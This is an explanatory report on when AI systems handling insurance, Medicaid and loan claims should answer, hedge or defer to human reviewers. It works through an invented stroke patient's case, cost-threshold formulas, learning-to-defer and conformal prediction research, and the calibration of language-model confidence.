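# Hedging and accountable commitment when AI handles insurance, benefit and credit claims

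## Committing, hedging and deferring on a claim

A claim is a person's request for an insurance payment or approval, a public benefit, or credit. The insurer, agency or lender answers with a determination, an official decision that has legal effect. People also receive a lot of guidance, meaning answers about what the rules say or how they apply, given before or outside a determination. Software has done parts of this work for decades. AI systems now also read medical notes, predict case outcomes and hold conversations, so they produce answers that used to come from a clerk, a nurse or a loan officer.

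A person or AI system handling a claim can commit, hedge or defer. Committing means giving a definite answer. Hedging means weakening the answer with wording such as "you may qualify" or "check with an adviser". Deferring means passing the case to a person, asking for more documents, or postponing the answer. Machine-learning researchers add abstention, in which a model refuses to answer because it does not know or is not sure enough. Someone must still decide what to do with the case after the model abstains, and usually they defer it. Each of these choices makes a different party bear the consequences of a mistake.

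### One patient, three claims

Joan, an invented example, is 68 and has had a stroke. Her hospital doctor wants to move her to an inpatient rehabilitation facility. She is covered by Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, through a privately run Medicare Advantage plan. Once home, she will need help washing and dressing. Medicaid, the state-run programme for people on low incomes, may pay for that help. She also wants to borrow $8,000 to replace her bath with a walk-in shower.

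The rehabilitation needs prior authorization, which means the hospital must get the insurer's approval before treatment for the insurer to pay. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), an issue brief from the health policy research organisation KFF, describes hospitals that use AI to write up patient visits and prepare requests, and insurers that use decision trees to generate approvals and newer models to predict coverage decisions from past ones. In a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states, 84% used AI or machine learning. That figure includes many other uses, such as disease management programmes, so it does not measure how many coverage decisions AI makes. When a Medicare Advantage denial is based on medical necessity, federal rules require a health care professional to review the case.

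Under a rule from CMS (2024), the federal agency that runs Medicare, from January 2027 the electronic systems that carry these requests must report one of the insurer's three possible replies: an approval and when it ends, a denial with a specific reason, or a request for more information. Since January 2026, Joan's insurer has had 72 hours to decide an urgent request and seven days for an ordinary one.

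Joan's prospects are poor. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 54% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation in June 2024, and patients or their doctors appealed 31% of those denials, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The federal health department's inspector general found in *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* that insurers reversed 43% of the denials that were appealed. So of 100 requests like Joan's, 54 were denied, about 17 of those denials were appealed, and about 7 were overturned.

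That 43% is an overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that the insurer or a reviewer reverses. It is not an error rate, because people with strong cases are probably likelier to appeal and nobody tests the denials that go unappealed. KFF adds that an insurer may give way early because an independent reviewer hears the case next, and losing there hurts the plan's quality rating. The inspector general reads the figures less charitably. Insurers reversed 95% of appealed denials for skilled nursing facilities, a less intensive kind of care, and HHS OIG concludes in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) that some patients were initially refused care they needed. The two readings overlap, since an insurer that gives way because it expects to lose has little confidence in its original denial.

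Joan's second claim starts when she asks a state AI chatbot whether Medicaid will pay for help at home. Some states now offer these chatbots to answer members' questions about eligibility, as Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports. Then she applies. *Implementing Benefits Eligibility + Enrollment Systems* (Smith, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 24 leaders in seven states to describe what happens after someone applies. An online portal takes the application. Other software compares her statements with outside records, including a commercial database of jobs and earnings. A rules engine, software that applies written eligibility rules as explicit logic and gives the same result for the same facts, makes an initial determination. A caseworker reviews it and makes the final one, and a separate component sends the letter.

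For the loan, the lender's software pulls Joan's credit report, a scoring model estimates how likely she is to repay, and a cut-off turns the estimate into an approval, a refusal or a request for proof of income. The three claims also depend on one another, so a vague answer to one makes the next harder to state correctly. Joan cannot say how much she can afford to repay until she knows whether Medicaid will pay for an aide, and she cannot plan for the aide until she knows whether she is going to rehabilitation or straight home.

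### Systems that decide and systems that advise

Two kinds of system appear in Joan's story. Determination systems (the insurer's prediction model, the state's rules engine and the lender's score) make or recommend the official decision. Guidance systems, such as the Medicaid chatbot, answer questions in conversation. Both kinds may use the same technology, and one organisation may run both. PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision*, a trade press article, describes insurers that combine AI for steering members before treatment with AI for settling the payment afterwards.

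Legally, a determination generally comes with a notice and some way to appeal, while guidance usually comes with neither. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, notes in its recommendation *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) that agencies generally hold that users cannot rely on what an automated tool tells them. Relying on an answer here means acting on it in a way that causes loss if it is wrong. According to the recommendation, people rely on these tools anyway because they type in their own circumstances and assume the reply takes all of them into account, which it may not. If Joan asks about home care and mentions that she owns a share in a plot of land, a chatbot that matches keywords may answer only the part about home care.

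Many AI systems can attach a level of confidence to an answer. An organisation can set a confidence threshold, above which the system answers and below which it defers. Suppose an insurer sets the threshold at 90%, and a model reads Joan's hospital notes and puts the chance that her request meets the insurer's criteria at 93%. The approval goes out without a nurse seeing it. The coverage rate, which is unrelated to insurance coverage, is the share of cases that the system answers itself. If 70 of every 100 requests clear the threshold, the coverage rate is 70%. How well the threshold works depends on the model's calibration, the agreement between its stated confidence and its accuracy. Answers given at 90% confidence should be right 90% of the time.

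A rules engine normally gives no such number. It is consistent, and people easily mistake consistency for correctness. In 2023, systems in 29 states were found to have checked Medicaid and children's insurance renewals by household when the rules required checking each individual. Smith and colleagues recount that hundreds of thousands of children wrongly lost coverage, and that adults on Medicaid did too. The mistake was in the code, so the systems did not flag these cases as uncertain.

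### Four answers to one question

Joan asks about the home care: "Am I entitled to this?" Here are four replies she might get, with invented figures.

| Kind of answer | What Joan reads |
|---|---|
| Bare commitment | "Yes, you are entitled to help at home." |
| Hedge | "You may be entitled to help at home, depending on your circumstances. Please check with an adviser." |
| Deferral | "A caseworker will look at your question and contact you." |
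| Accountable commitment | "Yes: 20 hours a week from 1 June. Your income of $1,100 a month and savings of $1,500 are under the programme's limits, and the nurse's assessment of 12 May found that you need help washing and dressing. The Department will pay for hours worked under this answer until it tells you in writing that the answer has changed. To dispute or correct anything here, contact the review desk with reference 4471. A caseworker will reply within five working days." |

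Now suppose Joan's share in the land counts as an asset and puts her over the limit. She told the state about it, but nobody counted it. Relying on a "yes", she hires an aide for 20 hours a week at $30 an hour, and has spent $2,400 by the time the official refusal arrives four weeks later.

Both a bare commitment and a hedge leave the risk with her. After a bare commitment, she will most likely have to pay the $2,400 herself, because the answer was definite enough to act on and the agency takes the usual position that its chatbot does not bind it. If the chatbot hedges and she hires someone anyway, she will most likely still have to pay, and the agency can point to its warning. If the hedge deters her from hiring anyone, she loses nothing, since she was never entitled. But she would have read the same hedge if she had been entitled, and would then have gone four weeks without help that the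 state owed her.

Deferral works better in this case if Joan waits, because the caseworker notices the land and Joan never hires the aide. The agency pays for the caseworker's time, and Joan has to wait for an answer. For a hospital patient, that wait can be expensive. A first refusal of post-acute care delayed it by five to six days on average, KFF reports. Many Medicare Advantage members owe a daily charge while they remain in hospital.

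Under the accountable commitment, the Department pays the $2,400 because it had the facts and wrote the rule into its software. Joan still loses the help from the day the correction reaches her, because the commitment covers what she did relying on the answer but does not make her eligible. A fair objection is that public money goes to someone the rules exclude, and that an agency that must pay for its mistakes may answer fewer questions, or only the easy ones. Whether the commitment is worth these drawbacks depends on how often the answers are wrong and how much people lose by waiting.

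An accountable commitment is a specific answer with stated grounds that a named organisation must honour or correct and that the person can challenge. This is a working definition, not a legal term, and it applies to a "no" as well as a "yes". The four parts depend on each other. If the answer is vague, there is nothing to honour. If the grounds are missing, Joan cannot see that they mention her savings but not her land, which is the one thing she could have put right before hiring anybody. If the answer binds no one, she is left with the $2,400 however well the agency explained it, and if there is no route to correction, a wrong refusal stands.

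Government agencies already issue something close to this, though slowly and on paper. ACUS's *Individualized Guidance* (2024) covers written answers on a person's own facts, such as the private letter rulings in which the US tax authority advises a taxpayer. Some of these letters have no binding effect, while others give the recipient a defence if the agency later takes enforcement action. Declaratory orders, a separate and more formal instrument, are legally binding. ACUS advises agencies to state in each letter how far the recipient may rely on it. It says that agencies deciding when to allow reliance should consider whether the person supplied accurate and complete information, how settled the facts and the law were, and whether refusing would cause significant hardship. The first consideration favours Joan, since she disclosed the land. If she had hidden it, the case for making the Department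 pay would be weak.

### Hedging by paperwork

An organisation can also hedge without cautious language, by repeatedly asking for more evidence. Suppose the state asks Joan for a bank statement. A month later it asks for a newer one, because the first is out of date, and then for a letter about the land. After three requests, she knows no more about her entitlement than if the state had told her "it depends", and she has had to do more work.

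Some requests for documents are proper. A useful test is whether the request identifies the fact in doubt and explains how it affects the decision. "Send the deed, because a share worth more than the limit would make you ineligible" is a deferral with grounds. A form letter listing several possible problems is closer to a hedge. A Missouri legal aid attorney quoted in *Medicaid paperwork problems continue to cost thousands of Missourians coverage* (Quinn, 2026) said that renewal letters often list several reasons, not all of them correct: "It's just what the system pulled."

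This sort of hedge can turn into a refusal without anyone deciding to refuse. *SNAP Work Requirements, Administrative Burden, and Procedural Denials* (Cook, Cox and East, 2026) uses the term "procedural denials" for denials over things like missing paperwork rather than ineligibility. Quinn reports that of the 333,265 Missourians who lost Medicaid between January 2025 and February 2026, 91.9%, or about 306,000 people, lost it this way because the state could not determine whether they still qualified. The state's spokesperson attributes most of these losses to forms and proofs that people did not send back. Advocates say that some clients sent everything, and that the computer closed their cases because staff had not started on the papers within 30 days. Both accounts can be true, and the totals do not show how many losses each explains, or how many people had stopped qualifying and saw no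 point in replying.

Official measures of accuracy can miss this. CBPP's *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* points out that the error rate in SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, leaves out eligible households that a state wrongly turns away, including those it turns away over procedure. CBPP is a policy institute that campaigns against cuts to the programme, but this point is about how the error rate is calculated. A state can try to lower its rate by asking for more documents, and the eligible people who give up applying will not count as errors.

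### Firm answers without grounds

It can be just as hard to hold anyone accountable for a definite answer. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) analysed the claim denials that insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, reported. The most common reason for denying an in-network claim was "Other", at 36%. Lack of medical necessity, the reason people tend to argue about, made up 5%. These are the categories that insurers report to the regulator. Insurers may give patients more detail in their letters, but the regulator can't learn from "Other" why they denied those claims.

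A denial of this kind has three of the four parts. It is specific, it comes from an insurer that must act on it, and the patient can appeal. But patients will find it hard to contest a reason they have not been given. They appealed fewer than 1% of denied in-network claims in 2024. Missing reasons are surely not the whole explanation for this low rate, since in a 2023 KFF survey only 40% of consumers believed they had a right to take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

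Sometimes the organisation cannot give its grounds, even for an exact figure. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of Medicaid home care, the benefit Joan is asking about, and thousands of residents lost hours. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state, told Axios that for more than a year and a half it had "nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked mechanically". His is the account of one side in the lawsuit.

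Since January 2026, the federal CMS rule on prior authorization has required the insurers it covers to give a specific reason whenever they deny a request, whether they reply by portal, fax or phone. Joan's hospital can therefore insist on a reason if her insurer refuses the rehabilitation. The rule excludes drugs, so it would not help her with a refused prescription.

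## When answering is better than deferring

Joan's insurer can answer her request now or pass it to a nurse. Wrong answers and delays both do harm, so the choice depends on which is likely to do more. The dollar amounts below are invented.

### The basic rule

Suppose a system's best answer is right with probability p, a wrong answer causes a loss L, and deferring the case costs d. A right answer costs nothing. The system is wrong with probability 1 − p, so answering costs (1 − p) × L on average. That is less than d when

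p > 1 − d/L

If a wrong answer costs $1,000 (L) and passing the case to a person costs $50 (d), answering is better when confidence is above 95%. Answering costs $30 on average at 97% confidence and $100 at 90%, which is twice the cost of passing the case on.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the general rule that a classifier should abstain when the expected loss of its best available answer exceeds the loss from abstaining. The rule goes back, in a less general form, to C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition.

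The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, not on the model's quality. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a paper on when a robot should ask before carrying out an instruction, likewise separates the confidence estimate, which describes the model, from the table of losses, which describes the operator's priorities. An insurer that buys a better model will answer more cases but has no reason to move the threshold.

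The system does not need to know p exactly. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. But errors matter when they put the estimate of p on the wrong side of the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Whether an AI model's confidence is accurate enough to serve as p is an empirical question.

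### When one deferral is not enough

A deferral may settle nothing, as with the state's repeated requests for Joan's papers. Suppose each round costs d and resolves the case with probability q. The expected total, C, is the cost of the first round plus, with probability 1 − q, the cost of starting again:

C = d + (1 − q) × C, which gives C = d/q

If q, the chance that a round resolves the case, is 0.25, a case takes four rounds on average and costs $200. The confidence threshold for answering falls to 1 − 200/1,000, or 0.80. A system that is 85% sure should defer if the caseworker will resolve the case in one round, and answer if it will take four. On a yes/no question where both mistakes cost $1,000, the likelier answer is right at least half the time, so answering never costs more than $500 on average. Deferring costs more than that if fewer than one round in ten resolves the case.

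Some claimants also give up. If each round carries a 5% chance that the claimant drops out and loses $1,000, the expected cost of deferral rises to about $333 and the threshold falls to 0.67. The formula also assumes that every round is equally likely to succeed. If the third request for documents is less likely to settle the case than the first, d/q understates the cost.

Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy for bad follow-up, though. At 0.80, the organisation accepts answers with a one-in-five chance of being wrong because its requests for information rarely resolve anything. If it asked first for the document that decides the case, q would rise and so would the threshold.

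### Approving, denying or deferring

Wrongly denying Joan care is usually worse than wrongly approving it, so the two mistakes need separate loss figures. A wrongful denial costs $2,000, a wrongful approval $400 and a deferral $100. Let p now be the probability that she is entitled to the care.

If p is the probability that a claim is valid, approving it costs $400 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than the $100 cost of deferring when p is above 0.75. Denying it costs $2,000 × p on average, which is less than $100 when p is below 0.05. Between 0.05 and 0.75, the system should defer. It needs more certainty to deny than to approve because a wrongful denial costs five times as much as a wrongful approval.

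Y. Y. Yao's theory of three-way decisions (accept, reject or defer) gives the same thresholds. Derner sets out the formula for the upper one. The numerator is the extra loss from wrongly approving a claim instead of deferring it, which is 400 − 100 = 300. The denominator is that 300 plus the extra loss from deferring a claim instead of correctly approving it, which is 100. The upper threshold is therefore 300/400, or 0.75.

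Now let the deferral take four rounds at $100 each. At $400 it is never the best choice, since approving costs less than that whenever there is any chance that Joan is entitled. The system should approve or deny at once, and the boundary lies where the two cost the same:

400 × (1 − p) = 2,000 × p, so p = 1/6

At that point either action costs about $333 on average, so deferral has no use once it costs more than that.

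Under the 1/6 boundary, the agency would approve someone with a 20% chance of being entitled because doing so keeps expected costs down. Where the law requires proof of eligibility, however, the agency cannot use this boundary, and its only lawful way to reduce expected costs is to make deferral cheaper.

### Whose costs count

These thresholds come from adding up everybody's costs. Joan bears most of the $2,000 from a wrongful denial, while the insurer or the taxpayer bears the $400 from a wrongful approval. An organisation that counts only its own costs will get different thresholds.

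An insurer may bear the whole $100 cost of a deferral in staff time but lose money on a wrongful denial only if the patient appeals. If one in five wrongly denied patients appeals, and each appeal costs the insurer $500, a wrongful denial costs it $100 on average, not the full $2,000. Denying then never costs the insurer more than deferring, so it stops deferring. It approves a claim only when p is above 0.80, where approving becomes cheaper than denying. It therefore refuses a patient with a 78% chance of being entitled, although counting the full $2,000 would favour approval. This calculation leaves out the money the insurer saves by not paying valid claims, which would push the threshold higher.

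The distortion can also cause too many deferrals. Suppose an agency must pay for both kinds of mistake but ignores the claimant's waiting time, which accounts for $80 of the $100 cost of a deferral. The agency then treats a deferral as costing $20, so it approves only above 0.95, denies only below 0.01, and defers every claim in between.

If a chatbot's answers are only guidance and do not bind the agency, the agency may count hardly any of the claimant's loss from a wrong answer. A wrong answer might cost the agency $10 in complaints, while passing the question to a caseworker costs $50. The agency then spends least by answering every question, including those on which the chatbot is little better than chance. Hedging also lets the agency ignore Joan's loss. An accountable commitment makes the agency count that loss, but it must also count her waiting time.

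### Coverage and error

Raising the threshold reduces errors among the cases the system answers and leaves more cases for people. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model sorts 1,000 requests into four levels of confidence: 500 at 99%, 200 at 96%, 200 at 85% and 100 at 60%. A wrong answer costs $1,000.

| Lowest confidence answered | Coverage rate | Wrong answers | Error rate among answered cases | Total cost, deferral at $50 | Total cost, deferral at $200 |
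|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | $30,000 | $105,000 |
| 96% | 70% | 13 | 1.9% | $28,000 | $73,000 |
| 85% | 90% | 43 | 4.8% | $48,000 | $63,000 |
| 60% | 100% | 83 | 8.3% | $83,000 | $83,000 |

A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage, the share of claims the AI answers rather than defers. Total cost is lowest at 70% coverage when a deferral costs $50 and at 90% when it costs $200. These points correspond to confidence thresholds of 0.95 and 0.80, respectively.

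Managers often set a target without putting a price on deferral. One might ask the AI to answer as many claims as possible while keeping errors under 2%, and another might ask for the fewest errors while answering 70% of claims. Franc and colleagues prove that both targets lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule, which is to answer the cases with the lowest expected loss, up to a threshold, and defer the rest. Either target therefore implies a price for deferral, even if nobody has discussed one. With the figures above, a manager who chooses to have 70% of claims answered is acting as if a deferral costs between $40 and $150.

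An average error rate can also be well below the error rate of the last answers added. At 90% coverage, 4.8% of the insurer's automated answers are wrong, but the rate is 15% among the 200 requests it added to get from 70% to 90%.

A model can have a better curve because it makes fewer mistakes or because it is better at identifying them, and the two are easy to confuse. According to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), the apparent benefit of training language models to abstain comes largely from better answers, while their choice of when to abstain improves little.

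### Deferring to someone who may be wrong

So far a deferred case has always ended in the right answer. Suppose instead that the reviewer is right with probability h. Deferring then costs d plus (1 − h) × L, and the system should answer when

p > h − d/L

With the original costs of $50 and $1,000, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.92 if reviewers are right 97% of the time. If they are right only 85% of the time on self-employed claimants, whose income is hard to work out, the threshold for those claims drops to 0.80. A model that is 90% sure should therefore defer an ordinary claim but answer one from a self-employed claimant. The rule needs an estimate of reviewers' accuracy, though how accurate they really are is a separate question.

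*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes learning to defer, in which the decision to defer depends on the reviewer's expected loss as well as the model's. The older method gives every deferral the same penalty, which the paper shows is the special case where the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case. In the paper's example, a model that is bad at spotting an unusual kind of melanoma should still make the prediction if the doctor is worse at it.

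The researchers tested the idea on records of criminal defendants and of patients. A second model, which had information the first lacked, simulated the human decision-maker. In one test, they reversed 30% of the simulated person's decisions about one subgroup. The system that had learned to defer then sent that person fewer cases from the subgroup and more from the others. It was more accurate at every deferral rate than a system trained with a fixed penalty, and the best combinations outperformed both the simulated person and a model working alone. No real reviewers took part, and random reversals only crudely approximate human error.

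Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when only mistakes are penalised, the best policy is to defer whenever the model's probability of being right is no higher than the expert's. They also show why it can be a mistake to train the model first and add the deferral rule later. Their example has two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple model trained on everybody fits neither group. It would do better to specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. Their solution is to train the model with "defer" as one more possible answer. This requires past cases with both the expert's decision and the correct outcome, and an insurer will often have only the expert's decision.

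### When reviewers are scarce

Assigning every deferral the same cost also assumes that a reviewer is available. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive each day, the system defers 30% of them, and a nurse can review 20 a day. Fifteen nurses could just keep up with the 300 deferred cases on an average day, but arrivals vary, and with no spare capacity the backlog keeps growing. To prevent this, deferred cases must arrive more slowly than the reviewers together can handle them, a condition that *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) takes from queueing theory. When this condition fails, the paper's method tolerates more errors in order to defer fewer cases.

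Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, argue against assigning a fixed penalty to each case referred to a review team of fixed size, because each added case delays every case behind it. In their mathematical model, the best policy refers only the riskier cases as the backlog grows. When the AI becomes less reliable, the policy refers more cases, which lengthens the queue. If workload and unreliability are together too high, no policy can meet its safety standard without the queue growing forever.

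*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) gives a threshold with the same form as Chow's, but replaces d with a marginal cost that includes the delay to later cases. In the table above, if a backlog raises this cost from $50 to $200, the 200 requests at 85% confidence no longer get human review, and 30 of them get wrong answers. Two patients with identical records could be treated differently because one applied in a busy week. The rule still minimises cost with the staff available, but the insurer's total rises from $28,000 to $63,000 per 1,000 requests, so it would be worth paying up to $35,000 to clear the backlog.

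In the model that Saketos and colleagues use, the system learns whether it was right only when it defers, and only after an expert has reached the case. If it becomes overconfident about one type of case, it stops deferring those cases and gets no feedback to correct the error. Their algorithm guards against this by using a worst-case estimate of its own accuracy until experts have reviewed enough cases. They tested it on mathematics and medical questions, and assumed that the experts were always right. An insurer similarly lacks feedback on denials that nobody appeals. It could get some by sending reviewers a random sample of its automated answers, regardless of the system's confidence.

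### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction attaches a formal guarantee to a model without trusting its confidence figures. It returns a set of possible answers, which for Joan's request might be "entitled" alone or both "entitled" and "not entitled". A natural policy is to answer when the set holds one answer and defer otherwise.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual procedure. It uses past cases, say 99, that the model did not train on and whose correct answers are known. Each case gets a score for how badly the model did, such as one minus the probability it gave to the correct answer. For a 90% guarantee, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. For a new case, the procedure includes every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

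The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. If the new case is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the set contains the correct answer. In general, the chance that the set contains the correct answer is at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate the user chose (here 10%). Statisticians call this chance "coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage rate.

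The guarantee applies to all cases together, including those the system defers, so the error rate can be higher among the cases it answers. Suppose the guarantee permits 100 errors in 1,000 claims. The system gives both possible answers for 400 claims, which it defers, and one answer for the other 600. A set with both answers can't be wrong, so all 100 errors may fall among the 600 claims the system answers, an error rate of nearly 17%.

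The guarantee is also an average over people. A method can meet a 90% guarantee by being right for 95% of 800 typical claimants and 70% of 200 unusual ones. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers wrongly describe the guarantee as "personalized". *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that when the predicted quantity is a continuous number, a method that guaranteed accuracy for each individual without assuming anything about the data would have to give infinitely wide ranges on average. Guarantees for groups chosen in advance are possible but need more data.

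The guarantee fails when new cases differ systematically from old ones, such as after a change in the income limit or a recession that brings in a different mix of applicants. *CLEAR* (2025) warns that some conformal methods fail "catastrophically" after slight departures from exchangeability, and that splitting data by time, as any real deployment does, is enough to violate that assumption. An insurer's calibration cases are also not a fair sample of future claims if it knows the correct answer only for denials that patients appealed.

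### Who gets an answer

When a model abstains from uncertain cases, average accuracy can improve while some people fare worse. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained models on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, and let them abstain when their confidence was low. Average accuracy rose on all five. On one language task, answering only half the cases instead of all of them raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst, which widened the gap between them from 12 points to 20. When the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more.

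A model that has learned a shortcut can be confidently wrong. In the X-ray data, patients with fluid around the lung often had a chest tube, so a model could learn to look for the tube. It would then be confidently wrong about patients with fluid and no tube, who may not have been treated yet. Raising the confidence threshold removes low-confidence answers but leaves these mistakes. The researchers chose datasets already known to contain such shortcuts, so their results show that this can happen but not how often it happens with claims. A benefits model could plausibly learn a similar shortcut, such as treating irregular pay as a sign of unreported income.

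Training the model to do well on its worst-served group largely solved the problem in these experiments, and abstention then helped every group. But this training requires knowing which group each person in the training data belongs to, which organisations do not always know.

Groups with equal error rates can still get unequal service. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) offers a method that keeps every group's error rate within the same limit, but acknowledges that groups whose cases are harder for the model will get fewer answers. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) describe the consequences of such a gap at a hypothetical consumer lender. Applicants from groups with thin or patchy credit records get uncertain predictions more often, so the lender sends more of them to manual review,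 which is slower and depends on the individual loan officer. They argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act, even though the lender applies the same uncertainty threshold to everyone.

One proposal is to show the loan officer the uncertain prediction with a warning rather than withhold it, though its proponents concede that nobody knows whether the warning leads to better decisions. The case against withholding it is especially strong for loans, because the officer cannot predict repayment any better than the model can. If the reviewer is no more likely to be right than the model, deferring makes the applicant wait longer without making the decision more accurate.

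## Whether an AI's stated confidence can be trusted

The rule for answering or deferring requires the probability that an answer is right, but an organisation has only the confidence figure its AI system states. If that figure is too high, the system answers claims it should have passed to a person.

### Measuring calibration

A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level c,

P(answer is right | stated confidence = c) = c

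Few systems give enough answers at exactly the same level to check this directly, so researchers sort answers into bins, such as all those between 80% and 90%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose an insurer's model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, and 780 of them are right. They all fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.78 − 0.90| = 0.12. The insurer expected 100 wrong answers and got 220. If a wrong answer costs $1,000 and a deferral costs $200, the model answers whenever its confidence is above 80%. It therefore answers every claim, and its errors cost $220,000, compared with $200,000 for deferring every claim.

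The Brier score is the average of (c − y)² across all answers, where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. In this example, the model states 90% confidence in each of 1,000 answers and gets 780 right. Each right answer adds 0.01 to the total and each wrong answer adds 0.81, so the score is (780 × 0.01 + 220 × 0.81)/1,000 = 0.186. If the model had stated 78% confidence each time, the score would have been 0.172.

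A model's confidence figures can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without helping an insurer decide which claims to defer. A model that gives 80% confidence on every claim and gets 800 of 1,000 right has an ECE of zero, but any threshold lets through either all of its answers or none. A second model also gets 800 right, but it gives 96% confidence on 500 claims, getting 480 right, and 64% on the other 500, getting 320 right. Its ECE is also zero, and the insurer can let it answer the first 500 and defer the rest.

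Researchers often use the AUROC to measure this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model that always gives 80% scores 0.5, no better than a coin toss, and the model that sorts its claims scores 0.75.

| 1,000 answers from each model | ECE | Brier score | Total cost, deferral at $200 |
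|---|---|---|---|
| 90% confidence on every claim, 780 right | 0.12 | 0.186 | $220,000 |
| 80% on every claim, 800 right | 0 | 0.160 | $200,000 |
| 96% on 500 claims (480 right), 64% on 500 (320 right) | 0 | 0.134 | $120,000 |
| 90% on every claim, 900 right | 0 | 0.090 | $100,000 |

The model in the last row has the best Brier score but can still be unreliable for some claimants. Suppose that 900 of its claims are of a common kind, on which it is 93% accurate, and 100 are of a rare kind, on which it is 63% accurate. It gets 837 + 63 = 900 right, matching its 90% confidence, but 37 of the 100 people with rare claims get a wrong answer. A detail like Joan's share in a plot of land can make a claim rare. Deferring the rare claims would cost $20,000 and prevent $37,000 of errors, but the insurer will discover this only if it thinks to measure accuracy separately for the right kinds of claim.

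### Where the number comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. When the whole answer is one token, such as a multiple-choice option's number, its probability can serve as the confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence this way in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The raw probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers corrected them by temperature scaling, which divides the model's internal scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They used 4.1 because it gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on 1,000 separate questions. In a choice between two options, dividing by 4.1 turns 99% confidence into 75%. The correction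 keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it improves calibration without making confidence better at separating good answers from bad ones.

Token probabilities are harder to use for longer answers because the model splits the probability among many wordings of the same answer, such as "You qualify" and "You are eligible." One workaround is to show the model its own answer in a new conversation, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of "yes." Researchers call this probability P(True). It still needs correcting against cases with known answers, and some providers do not show customers token probabilities.

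Another method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and measure how often its answers agree. If it replies "eligible" eight times out of ten, its confidence is taken to be 80%. This works with any model but multiplies the computation needed, and it misses mistakes the model makes every time. A model that misreads the asset rule, for example, may do so in all ten replies and so appear certain.

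The simplest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask it for a number or a phrase. Kumaran and colleagues showed four models their own answers and had them choose from ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In every model, the phrases separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the corrected token probabilities did. The two measures also correlated only at about 0.3 to 0.4, so an organisation that switches from one to the other needs to set a new threshold.

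An AI's stated confidence can be very far from its actual accuracy on difficult questions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions. The expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini gave an average confidence of 91% and had an ECE of 0.84.

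### Why training can reward guessing

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the problem first to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Facts that follow no pattern and appear only once are hard to learn this way. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A county's exceptions to a benefit rule may be as arbitrary and as rarely written down.

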